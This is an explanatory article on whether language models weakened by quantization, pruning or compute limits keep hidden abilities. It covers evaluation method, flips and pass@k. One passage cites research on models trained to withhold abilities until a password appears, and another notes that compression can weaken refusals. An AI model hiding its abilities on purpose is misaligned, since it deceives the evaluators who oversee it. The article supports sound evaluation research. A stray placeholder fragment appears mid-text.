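# Hidden abilities in AI models weakened by compression or lack of compute

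## What it means for a weakened model to have a hidden ability

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Developers often weaken a finished model on purpose, mostly because the full version takes too much memory or money to run. The weakened model then scores lower on some tests, but a lower score doesn't show whether the model has lost an ability or still has it in a form the test doesn't detect. An ability that remains undetected in this way is called a hidden, or latent, capability.

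A model can be weakened in several ways. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so nearby values round to the same number. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero or removes whole parts of the model. A limit on inference compute doesn't change the weights but restricts how much computation the model can use while answering, for instance by limiting how much text it can write before giving its final answer.

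### How a model arrives at an answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs can give different answers.

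Suppose an exam question is how many grams of sodium chloride are needed to make 250 millilitres of a 0.5 molar solution. One mole of the salt weighs 58.44 grams, so the answer is 0.5 × 0.25 × 58.44, or about 7.3 grams. A common mistake is to forget the volume, which gives 29.2. Suppose also that a compressed model assigns probability 0.40 to the token "2", on the way to 29.2, and 0.35 to the token "7". Greedy decoding picks the most likely token, so the model answers 29.2 every time and scores zero on the question in a test that uses this method. With sampling, the model starts on the right answer in about 35 runs out of 100.

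### Two questions that need different comparisons

One can ask what a weakened model retains, or whether weakening brings out an ability that the intact model did not show. People confuse these questions, but an experiment that answers one may not help answer the other.

Testing what a model retains after compression requires questions that the uncompressed model could answer, because otherwise a failure might involve something the model could never do. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, a study of pruned models, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept only questions that the uncompressed model got right both when it wrote the answer itself and when it chose from a list. They then pruned the model and asked the same questions again in both formats.

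A test of whether weakening reveals an ability should instead use questions that the intact model gets wrong. If rounding the weights raises the probability of "7" slightly above that of "2", the quantized model answers the salt question correctly under greedy decoding. But such small changes also turn some right answers wrong, and on a long test they will turn a few wrong answers right by chance. The intact model might also have produced 7.3 in a third of its samples if anyone had drawn them. A real finding would need to show a gain that holds on fresh questions, over an intact model given the same prompts, number of attempts and room to work out an answer.

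The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a model by its architecture and parameters, and treat the decoding rule and the prompt as conditions of the test. By this definition, a quantized or pruned copy is a different model from the original, while a model given little compute is the same model tested under worse conditions. If a compressed copy succeeds at a task, its success is therefore direct evidence only about the copy. They do allow that if a very small amount of further training produces an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it. Similarly, a compressed copy's success could be indirect evidence that the original had the ability, provided the compression added no information about the task.

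### Four causes of one wrong answer

Suppose a weakened model answers the salt question with 29.2 grams. The same wrong number could come about in four ways.

The ability may be *lost*, because compression has destroyed whatever in the weights linked volume to quantity, and the model no longer favors 7.3 over any other number. It may be *demoted*, as in the example above, where 7.3 still ranks near the top but below 29.2. It may be *suppressed*, because someone trained the model to withhold its chemistry answers or make them worse. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built models like this, with abilities that stay hidden until the prompt contains a password. Or the answer may be *cut short*, because a token limit stopped the model after 0.5 × 58.44, when it would have multiplied all three numbers if it had been able to write out its working.

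Each cause predicts a different response when the tester changes something. The table gives the pure cases, over many questions of the same type.

| Change to the test | Lost | Demoted | Suppressed | Cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer four answers to choose from | No better than chance | Usually right | At chance or below | Unreliable, since the sum is unfinished |
| Draw many samples of the same length | Right only by luck | Right in a fair share | Seldom right | Seldom right |
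| Raise the token limit | No change | Little change | Little change | Usually right |
| Supply the password, if there is one | No change | No change | Usually right | No change |

In practice, a pruned model can have both a demoted answer and too few tokens. A score well below chance hints at suppression, because consistently avoiding the right option requires information about which one it is. But a tempting wrong option, such as 29.2, can produce the same pattern in an honest model that has lost the method.

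Wen and colleagues set out to test whether a weakened model's missing answers are erased or only demoted. They reason that an erased answer should fail in multiple choice, lie far down the model's ranking and rarely appear under a wider search, while a demoted one should pass all three checks. In one example, the models were asked when the Azores were discovered. The intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned copy wrote "the 15th century", but the copy still ranked the first token of the expected answer third and chose the right option from a list.

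The example is odd because 1427 is in the 15th century, so the pruned model's answer was vaguer than the expected one but hardly false, and part of the "error" lies in the marking. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) makes the broader point that one failed item is not enough for a diagnosis, since unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer can all produce it. Testers have to rule these out before considering any of the four causes.

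### Latent relative to what?

Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance, such as a better prompt, more attempts or a little extra training. A latent capability is an ability that a model does not show on an ordinary test but does show under a stated elicitation procedure that does not supply the answer.

The definition names a procedure because a latent capability and an absent one can look identical on the ordinary test, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. The salt calculation might be latent relative to twenty samples and still fail to appear when the tester adds one worked example to the prompt. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses "capability" for what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". Stating the procedure is useful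 for hidden abilities too, because nobody can check a claim that omits it.

The definition needs the clause about supplying the answer because, if a procedure could supply it, every model would have every ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model prints the correct sum, but nobody would count this as addition.

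Extra training falls somewhere between giving a model a neutral prompt and dictating the answer to it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), a philosophy paper, offers a criterion from the human case. Someone who knows English but can't speak it because of a brain lesion would regain the ability if the impediment were removed, whereas someone who never learned English would need something added. This criterion is hard to apply to extra training, because a few hundred examples might either remove an impediment or add something the model lacked.

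Donoway and colleagues try to measure how much a procedure adds. Their quantity, excess description length, starts from the model's loss on each training example just before it learns from that example. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label; in base 2 it equals the number of bits one would need to tell the model the label. Add up those losses over *n* examples, then subtract what the finished model would still need for *n* new ones:

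EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here θᵢ₋₁ is the weights before example *i*, ℓ is the loss on that example, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on unseen examples. If a model guesses blindly among four options on its first ten training examples, for a loss of 2 bits each, and then gets every question right, including new ones, its excess description length is 20 bits. Training on random labels gives about zero, because nothing learned from them helps on new questions.

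A small number suggests that training elicited an ability the model already had. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure across several model families and task types, reports that eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to comparable performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap under study. So little training can have a large effect because the model may only need to learn which kind of reply the task requires. For example, a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". Each is correct in some setting, and a single example shows the model which kind to give.

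Early gains in training may come from learning the answer format, which reveals little about the underlying skill, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer tokens. The measure also depends on the training algorithm, so it distinguishes eliciting an ability from teaching it only by degree, with no natural cut-off.

Multiple choice is a borderline case under the definition. Picking 7.3 from a list of four shows that the model can still tell it from three wrong answers, but not that the model can come up with 7.3 itself.

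The definition would also become meaningless if it allowed unlimited guesses. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and draws every token at random from the vocabulary. With the 151,936-token vocabulary of the model that Wen and colleagues pruned, UNIFORM would produce a given three-token answer about once in 3.5 quadrillion attempts. But if one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches certainty as *k* grows for any *p* above zero. The problem arises in practice with four-option questions, since blind guessing gets a given one right at least once in ten attempts about 94% of the time.

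A claim that a model has a hidden ability needs to specify a limit on attempts and a minimum success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a task as within a model's capability if the probability of success under a compute budget exceeds a set threshold, which excludes "lucky guesses". The right threshold depends on the purpose. Harding and Sharadin note that a single success may be reason enough for concern if the ability is dangerous.

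### Competence, performance and trying

The idea that a system can be better than its test results has a long history in linguistics and psychology. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge a speaker has, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argues that research on machines should borrow the distinction. His two cases from psychology show that a failure can hide an ability or reflect a real lack of one. Babies drop their toys as though they didn't know that things fall. But in experiments that require only watching, and so no motor control, they stare longer at objects that appear to float than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised, which shows that they had the knowledge. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers do not learn to talk, possibly because of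 their vocal tract, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

"Knowledge" is a loaded word for a computer program, so *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) instead defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. The paper lists three things that can make a model perform badly even though it is competent. First, the test may demand an unrelated skill. For example, models often look worse at grammar when they must state which of two sentences is better than when researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to each. Second, the model's computation may be cut short. Third, one process inside the model may interfere with another.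 For example, small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) can contain a general method for the sums while memorised answers still interfere with it.

Firestone's example of babies applies only partly to compressed models. A baby's clumsy hands are separate from its understanding of gravity, but quantization and pruning change the same weights that hold the model's competence. We therefore can't assume that the competence survived intact and that every failure comes from an obstacle to showing it. A tight token limit is much more like the clumsy hands, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

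Harding and Sharadin use the distinction to define capability. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". More exactly, under some set of test conditions, the model's output must be correct across many questions whenever that output is best explained as directed at the task. To check whether an output is directed at the task, they propose a behavioural test. The output should change when the tester alters something that matters to the task and stay the same otherwise. In the salt question, doubling the volume should double the answer, and writing "NaCl" for "sodium chloride" should not change it. A model that prints 29.2 for every volume fails the test, and its behaviour is better described as multiplying two of the three numbers. The evaluator treats outputs that fail as non-attempts and sets them aside before judging reliability.

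The main objection is that trying belongs to creatures with intentions, and a language model may have none. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* declines to infer intent from outputs at all. Harding and Sharadin reply that nothing in their account hangs on the word. "Trying" is shorthand for an explanation that predicts what the model will do when the input changes, and such predictions can be right or wrong whatever goes on inside. I think [placeholder]

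## How quantization and pruning damage a model

Most of a language model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. Each row of a matrix multiplies a list of inputs, computed from the text by an earlier part of the model, by the row's weights and adds up the results. Quantization and pruning change the weights and therefore these sums, and the errors pass through many later layers before the model chooses a token. The harm depends on which weights change and how large their inputs are.

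### Rounding the weights

Round-to-nearest is the simplest form of quantization. With N bits per weight, the step size is

step = largest absolute weight / 2^(N−1)

and each weight becomes the nearest whole multiple of the step. The computer then stores only the multiple, which is a small integer, and one copy of the step. Take a row with the weights −0.80, 0.22, 0.12 and 0.04. The largest absolute weight is 0.80, so the step is 0.80/128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits and 0.80/8 = 0.1 at 4 bits. Suppose the last input is ten times as large as the others.

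| Weight | Input | Weight at 8 bits | Weight at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | 1 | −0.80 | −0.8 |
| 0.22 | 1 | 0.21875 | 0.2 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.11875 | 0.1 |
| 0.04 | 10 | 0.0375 | 0 |
| **Sum of weight × input** | | | |
| −0.06 | | −0.0875 | −0.50 |

Only the 8-bit row is close to the original. Nearly all of the 4-bit error comes from the smallest weight, which rounds to zero even though its input is large. The largest weight contributes to this error because it sets the step for the whole row. Practical systems limit this problem by giving each small group of weights, often 128, its own step. The formula for the step varies slightly. *The Cost of Compression* (Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2023), for example, divides the width of the range by 2^N − 1.

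GPTQ and AWQ are widely used methods that improve on plain rounding. Both run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to see what inputs each weight receives. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) describes GPTQ as minimising the error in each layer's output and AWQ as protecting the weights that receive large inputs.

GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the ones it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far. Suppose it starts with the 0.04, which rounds to zero and lowers the sum by 0.40. Raising the second weight from 0.22 to 0.62 restores the 0.40, and 0.62 then rounds to 0.6. The row now gives −0.10, much closer to −0.06 than the result of plain rounding. Compensating is easy here because there is only one list of inputs. Calibration data contain many lists with different proportions, and no adjustment suits them all, so GPTQ uses adjustments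 that keep the squared error small across the sample.

AWQ would instead multiply the 0.04 by a factor such as 4 before rounding, and divide its input by the same factor. The weight becomes 0.16 and rounds to 0.2, the input falls to 2.5, and their product is 0.5. That is still above the correct product of 0.4, but closer than the zero produced by plain rounding.

These methods work well enough that people commonly use 4-bit weights to run models on cheaper hardware. In *UNICOMP* (2026), von Rad, Cao and Geiger report that 4-bit quantization shrank the file for LLaMA-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, from 14.96 to 5.40 gigabytes. Some schemes also round the inputs while the model runs, which saves more computation but adds a second source of error.

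### Removing weights

Pruning methods differ in how they choose which weights to remove. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input in the calibration data, and removes those with the lowest products in each row. The table adds a second row to the example, and both methods must remove half the weights in each row.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
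|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical input size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Row A, weights | −0.80 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Row A, Wanda scores | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Row B, weights | 0.30 | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Row B, Wanda scores | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Both methods remove 0.20 and 0.01 from row B. In row A, magnitude pruning removes 0.12 and 0.04, while Wanda removes 0.22 and 0.12, keeping the 0.04 because its input is large. Row A's output is −0.06 when intact, −0.58 after magnitude pruning, and −0.40 after Wanda, which is closer to the original but still far off.

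SparseGPT goes further by also changing the weights that remain. If it kept the same two weights as Wanda, it could raise the 0.04 to 0.074 and restore the sum to −0.06. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, write its goal as

min ‖WX − W̃X‖²

where W is the original matrix, W̃ is a matrix with the required zeros, and X holds the inputs from the calibration data. In words, SparseGPT looks for the sparse matrix whose outputs on the calibration text differ least from the original's.

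Pruning can set weights to zero anywhere in the model or follow a pattern such as 2:4, which keeps two of every four neighbouring weights. Unrestricted pruning does less damage, but some hardware can skip the zeros in a 2:4 pattern. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, von Rad and colleagues measured about 41,500 tokens per second before pruning and about 71,200 after pruning with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern. Unrestricted pruning hardly changed the speed, and neither kind of pruning made the file smaller in their setup.

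Calibration data matter because a weight's measured importance depends on the text used to measure it. If the fourth input were rarely large in the sample, so that its typical size was 1, the 0.04 in row A would score 0.04 and Wanda would delete it. Any task that relies on that input would then suffer. SparseGPT and Wanda use web text by default, and von Rad and colleagues recovered part of a pruned model's lost arithmetic ability by using reasoning problems instead. The same change gave quantized models no significant benefit.

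### Answers that change in both directions

Developers usually check a compressed model by comparing its accuracy with the original's. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) showed that this comparison can miss many changed answers. The researchers applied six quantization schemes to chat models with 6 to 70 billion weights and tested the compressed models on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the 16-bit models, yet up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which the paper calls flips. This count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise the multiple-choice figures by a further 20 to 40%. Only one scheme, GPTQ with 8-bit weights and unrounded inputs, kept flips to about 1%.

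It seems odd that the gains almost match the losses, since a damaged model has three ways to get a four-option question wrong and only one way to get it right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance with what they call the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. In the salt question from the previous section, the margin was 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05, so a slight change to the weights could swap 29.2 and 7.3. Models tend to have smaller margins when they are wrong, so their wrong answers are easier to change. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in more than 50 subjects, the average margin for Llama-2-70B was 0.758 on questions it got right and 0.434 on those it got wrong.

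Quantization therefore changes wrong answers more easily than right ones. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of that model's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones. If a model with these rates started with 600 right and 400 wrong answers on a 1,000-question test, it would lose 30 right answers, and 53 of its wrong answers would change. If those 53 were distributed at random among the three other options, about 18 would become right. The true number is higher because the right option is often one of the likelier ones. The gains therefore roughly offset the losses, and the score barely changes.

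To test whether compression had taught the models anything, Dutta and colleagues added Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) to the weights of an uncompressed Llama-3-8B. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, accuracy fell from 49.39% to 48.97%, while 8.23% of answers flipped. These figures imply that the noise made the model newly wrong on about 4.3% of the questions and newly right on about 3.9%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy rose slightly, from 53.24% to 53.49%, and 6.05% of answers flipped.

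Random numbers contain no information about arithmetic or science, so a correct answer that only the compressed model gives is not by itself evidence of a hidden ability. The intact model may have partly learned the right answer and ranked it a close second. But a model that had learned nothing relevant and scored two options almost equally would flip to the right answer about as readily. A second quantized copy that also answers correctly adds less evidence than one might expect, because the same low-margin questions tend to flip under several schemes.

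A change of software engine, a restart or a different grouping of questions into batches can cause flips even when the weights stay the same. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small models that make one decision per input, describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that subtracts these flips. Some early figures are hard to interpret without this baseline. Dutta and colleagues ran one 8-bit scheme, SmoothQuant, in different software from the rest. In the first version of their paper, SmoothQuant changed 36.4% of Yi-34B's correct answers, compared with 5.8% for 4-bit GPTQ. The difference may arise because SmoothQuant rounds the inputs as well as the weights, but the software may also have contributed.

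The share of answers that flip also depends on the task. Two quantization schemes, one at 8 bits and one at 4, flipped 10 to 25% of answers on GSM8K, where a model must write out several steps. They flipped only 2 to 4% on TriviaQA, which asks for short facts and was easy for the models.

It is less clear whether flips matter to users. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' replies in 80 short conversations, and reported that models with many flips did worse. Llama-2-70B's score fell from 7.43 out of 10 to 6.80 under 4-bit GPTQ, but Llama-2-13B's rose from 6.52 to 6.81 under a different 4-bit scheme that flips many answers. With so few conversations, differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

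### Slow decline, then collapse

Light compression often does little damage, but slightly heavier compression can then ruin the model. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* tracked this in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion weights, on five multiple-choice tasks. The study measured accuracy and used a technique called conformal prediction to measure how many answers a model could not rule out. The experimenters take questions with known answers and find a rule, such as a probability cut-off, under which the options that pass include the right one 90% of the time. They then apply the rule to new questions and count the options that pass. A confident and accurate model leaves one option per question, while an uncertain model leaves several.

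The next table follows Llama-3.1-8B as Wanda removes more of its weights, using one of the study's two scoring rules.

| Share of weights removed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, accuracy (%) | 87.0 | 86.7 | 86.1 | 83.9 | 81.1 | 61.8 |
| Reading comprehension, options left | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Commonsense, accuracy (%) | 56.9 | 56.3 | 58.0 | 59.1 | 48.4 | 28.0 |

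Removing the first 40% of the model's weights lowers its reading comprehension score by six points, and removing the next 10% lowers it by another nineteen. The commonsense score first rises by 2.2 points, but this is weak evidence of a hidden ability because each task had only 1,000 test questions. If 150 answers flipped at random, the net change would have a standard deviation of about 12 questions, or 1.2 points. The rise is a little under two standard deviations, and it is one of dozens of results in the study.

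Scores drop similarly when precision is lowered. Llama-2-7B scored 67.2% in reading comprehension at 16 bits, about 65 to 67% with 8-bit weights and inputs, 62.7% with 6-bit ones and 30.7% with 4-bit ones. The 4-bit score comes from a different rounding method, so precision may not explain the whole drop. Leaving the inputs at 16 bits helps a lot. When only the weights were reduced to 4 bits, the same model stayed within about four points of its original average.

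Most quantization methods are too coarse at 2 bits, even when they compress only the weights. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on short factual questions from PopQA. The intact model got 26.0% right. At 2 bits it got 1.9% or less under GPTQ, AWQ and one other method, but 12.3% under a method designed for extreme compression. A claim that "a 2-bit model" has lost an ability is therefore incomplete unless it names the method.

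Compression can make a model's answers less certain even when its accuracy barely changes, so a stable score can hide this damage. Under 4-bit AWQ, the average accuracy of Llama-2-13B fell by one point, from 60.7% to 59.7%, while the number of options left rose from 2.60 to 2.80. That increase is small, and with 4-bit weights it rarely exceeded half an option in any model.

The opposite case is more relevant to hidden abilities. When Wanda removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy over the five tasks fell from 66.3% to 43.7%, but the average number of options needed to include the right answer 90% of the time rose only from 2.45 to 2.94. Each question had four real options, plus "I don't know" and "None of the above", and a model guessing blindly among the four real ones would need about 3.6. The pruned model therefore still had some information about which answers were plausible,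 even on questions where it ranked a wrong one first.

Models with more weights usually withstand compression better. A method that rounds both weights and inputs to 4 bits cut Llama-2-7B's multiple-choice score from 47.1% to 22.0%, which is no better than guessing. Llama-2-70B lost six points under the same method. Von Rad and colleagues found an even wider spread between model sizes in mathematics, where pruned models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights kept only 6 to 25% of their original GSM8K scores.

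### Does knowledge or reasoning go first?

Early studies suggested that compression especially damaged factual knowledge. In 2023, developers mostly judged compressed models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, built a set of tests called LLM-KICK to show damage that perplexity did not detect. They pruned and quantized Vicuna, a chat model, and called a compressed copy acceptable if it lost no more than 5% of the original's performance. On questions that required the model to write a fact, every pruning method failed this standard once it had removed 30 to 35% of the weights, although perplexity had barely changed. Yet models missing half their weights could still answer well when the prompt included a document containing the fact, so pruning seemed to damage recall more than the ability to use a text.

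Namburi and colleagues also reported a rapid loss of knowledge once pruning passed 50%. Their evidence applies less directly to current chat models because they tested factual recall only in older models trained to fill in missing words. They tested Vicuna and a similar model on yes-or-no reading questions, physical common sense and pronoun puzzles, which hardly measure stored facts. They also chose which weights to prune by magnitude alone.

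In UniComp, von Rad and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that compression largely preserves factual recall but degrades multi-step reasoning, multilingual ability and instruction following. Their framework covers seven compression methods and more than 40 datasets, with LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B as the main models. When Wanda removed half of LLaMA's weights, for example, the model kept 84% of its knowledge score and 40% of its reasoning score.

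The format of the tests explains part of the disagreement. UniComp measures knowledge only with multiple-choice questions, whereas two of its three reasoning tests require the model to write out a solution. A model that has lost all its knowledge would still score about 25% on four-option questions by guessing, but close to zero on a written calculation. UniComp's percentages don't correct for this. The last column below does, by subtracting 25 points from both the intact and the pruned score before dividing.

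| Test for LLaMA-3.1-8B | Format | Intact (%) | Half pruned (%) | Share kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Choice | 79.1 | 68.2 | 86% | 80% |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | Choice | 61.4 | 40.6 | 66% | 43% |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science) | Choice | 33.3 | 23.3 | 70% | None |
| GSM8K (word problems) | Written | 76.8 | 19.5 | 25% | 25% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Written | 30.2 | 7.6 | 25% | 25% |

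The correction makes the gap much smaller. MMLU, the broadest knowledge test in the table, drops to 43%, not far above the mathematics tests. Much of the high knowledge score comes from common-sense tests such as HellaSwag, which require a plausible continuation of a scene rather than a fact. GPQA-Diamond, which counts towards the reasoning score, looks robust at 70%, but scores on it are at chance after pruning. Von Rad and colleagues attribute this apparent robustness to the multiple-choice format. Jaiswal and colleagues had noticed the same effect in 2023, when pruned models' scores fell more gradually on MMLU than on questions that required the model to write out a fact.

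Guessing on multiple-choice tests does not fully explain the gap between knowledge and reasoning scores after quantization. With 4-bit GPTQ, LLaMA's MMLU score stayed at 61.4%, while its MATH-500 score fell from 30.2% to 19.8%. The length of the answers could produce this gap even if compression harmed every step equally. Suppose compression lowers the chance of getting a single step right from 98% to 94%. Accuracy on one-step questions would fall by four points, but the chance of completing ten steps without an error would fall from 82% to 54%. Von Rad and colleagues likewise suggest that small errors build up over long reasoning. If so, the tests may show that compression does more harm to long answers, without showing that it harms reasoning itself more than knowledge.

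A fairer test of knowledge would ask the model to write out facts. Wu and colleagues did this with PopQA and found that even mild compression, such as 4-bit GPTQ, made 22 to 35% of previously correct answers wrong. The intact Llama had answered 26% of the questions correctly, so the loss amounts to roughly 6 to 9 questions in every hundred. (The formula in their paper divides by all the questions, but on that basis the loss could not exceed 26%.) Overall accuracy stayed fairly stable, so other answers must have flipped from wrong to right. This suggests that many of the "lost" facts were probably answers the model had only just favoured.

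The choice of model matters at least as much as the kind of task. After the same Wanda pruning that left LLaMA with a quarter of its GSM8K score, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 87% of its score, falling from 86.7% to 75.8%. Qwen also lost little on any reasoning test when quantized. A ranking of which abilities best survive compression in one model may therefore not apply to another. Von Rad and colleagues also suggest that developers, who have long tuned compression methods against tests like MMLU, may have learned to protect the abilities those tests measure.

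None of these studies compares factual knowledge and reasoning in both formats on the same models. The evidence so far suggests that pruning severely damages both knowledge and reasoning, and that multiple-choice tests understate the damage to knowledge. It also suggests that 4-bit quantization mainly harms long written solutions in the more sensitive models.

Studies disagree about which facts are most at risk. Wu and colleagues found that models lost a larger share of what they knew about famous subjects than about obscure ones. With the lightest form of layer removal, for example, Llama lost 19% of its correct answers about obscure subjects and 38 to 40% of those about more popular ones. Ning and colleagues found specialised knowledge about particular characters more fragile than broad academic knowledge. Wu and colleagues made the better comparison because they compared questions within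 one test, while Ning and colleagues compared two tests that may differ in much besides the rarity of the facts. However, the pattern Wu and colleagues found was less consistent on a second dataset.

UniComp's finding about languages also needs care, because its multilingual score averages an exam in 14 languages with an English test of social bias. On the exam alone, pruned LLaMA kept 73% of its original score, compared with 66% on the English MMLU, so this case shows no extra harm to other languages. The comparison is rough because the two exams contain different questions. The extra harm does look real under 4-bit GPTQ, where the multilingual exam score fell from 56.0% to 49.3% while the English MMLU score did not change.

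Ning and colleagues tested more than 35 compressed checkpoints and found that models usually kept more of their ability to follow single instructions than of their ability to follow every instruction in a prompt at once. A model asked for three sentences without the letter "e" might still write three sentences but use the letter, and a test that accepts only full compliance would give it no credit.

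Compression can also change whether a model refuses a request. Across 17 combinations of model and method, von Rad and colleagues found no significant link between how much task performance a model kept and how much safety it kept. Safety here includes refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to get around a refusal. GPTQ preserved knowledge almost perfectly in both main models, yet cut their safety scores to 84% and 87% of the original. A compressed copy that answers a question the intact model declined may therefore have stopped refusing without gaining any skill.

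## Why one answer to one question understates ability

Tests can miss abilities in intact models too. In a standard test, the tester asks each question once, in one wording, and marks one answer. The right answer may rank just below the one the model gives, or the format may require a skill that the test isn't meant to measure. The wording may not make clear what kind of reply the tester wants. The model may also compute information that doesn't appear in its written answer.

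### Counting more than the top answer

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows how much a single answer can understate a model's ability. The experimenters trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They selected 29 GSM8K word problems that the model got wrong under greedy decoding both before this training and right after it. When they sampled 64 answers per problem from the original model, 23.5% were correct on average, and the model solved all 29 problems at least once.

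The usual measure for such experiments is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that succeeds in 2% of samples has a pass@100 of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. In practice nobody knows the true success rate, so testers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only wrong answers. With four samples, one of them right, there are six possible pairs. Three pairs contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. If fewer than k of the samples are wrong, every selection includes a right answer and pass@k is 1.

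A shortcut is to put the observed rate, 1/4, into the formula for a known success rate, which gives 44%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that this shortcut's results are too low on average. A run with unluckily few successes lowers the result more than an equally lucky run raises it. The longer formula does not have this bias.

A model's score on a whole test is the average of pass@k over the questions. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models. Model A gets each question right half the time, while model B always gets half the questions right and never gets the others. Both score 50% with one attempt. With ten attempts, A scores 99.9% and B still scores 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting pass@k at several values of k from 1 to 256, because training can raise the score at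 one end of that range and lower it at the other.

### Guessing the answer and picking it out

A high pass@k is weak evidence of ability if guessing would do as well. Ten blind guesses at a four-option question have a 94% chance of including the right answer, compared with 87% for a hundred attempts by the model with a 2% success rate. *INFUSER* (2026), a study of a training method, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons for this reason.

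Some questions with written answers are almost as easy to guess. Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on computer-generated probability problems. It solved them all with 8,192 attempts per problem, but there were only 30 different correct answers across the whole set. Guessing at random among those 30 would solve about 97% of the problems within 100 attempts.

In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues built a better guesser, which lists answers in order of how common they are in the training set. It outperformed repeated sampling from some language models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, and EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions, the paper reports similar or better results than sampling with far fewer attempts. The evidence for an ability is therefore how far a model beats a good guesser given the same number of attempts.

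A tester can also require a model to answer a question correctly more than once. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of questions that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its samples. On five kinds of mathematics problem, their starting model got 14.9% of questions right in at least a fifth of its samples, but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths. They also prove that pass@k is an average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, weighted by k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 100, about 95% of the weight falls on values of τ below 3%, so pass@100 mostly measures whether a model ever gets a question right.

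A user who draws a hundred samples also needs some way to pick out the right one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how hard this can be. The study put about 1,700 factual questions to three chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights and drew 1,000 samples per question. Greedy decoding got 21.2% of the questions right on average. A perfect judge choosing among the samples would have scored 44.3%, so the models could produce right answers to about twice as many questions as greedy decoding suggested. Choosing the most frequent answer scored only 22.0%.

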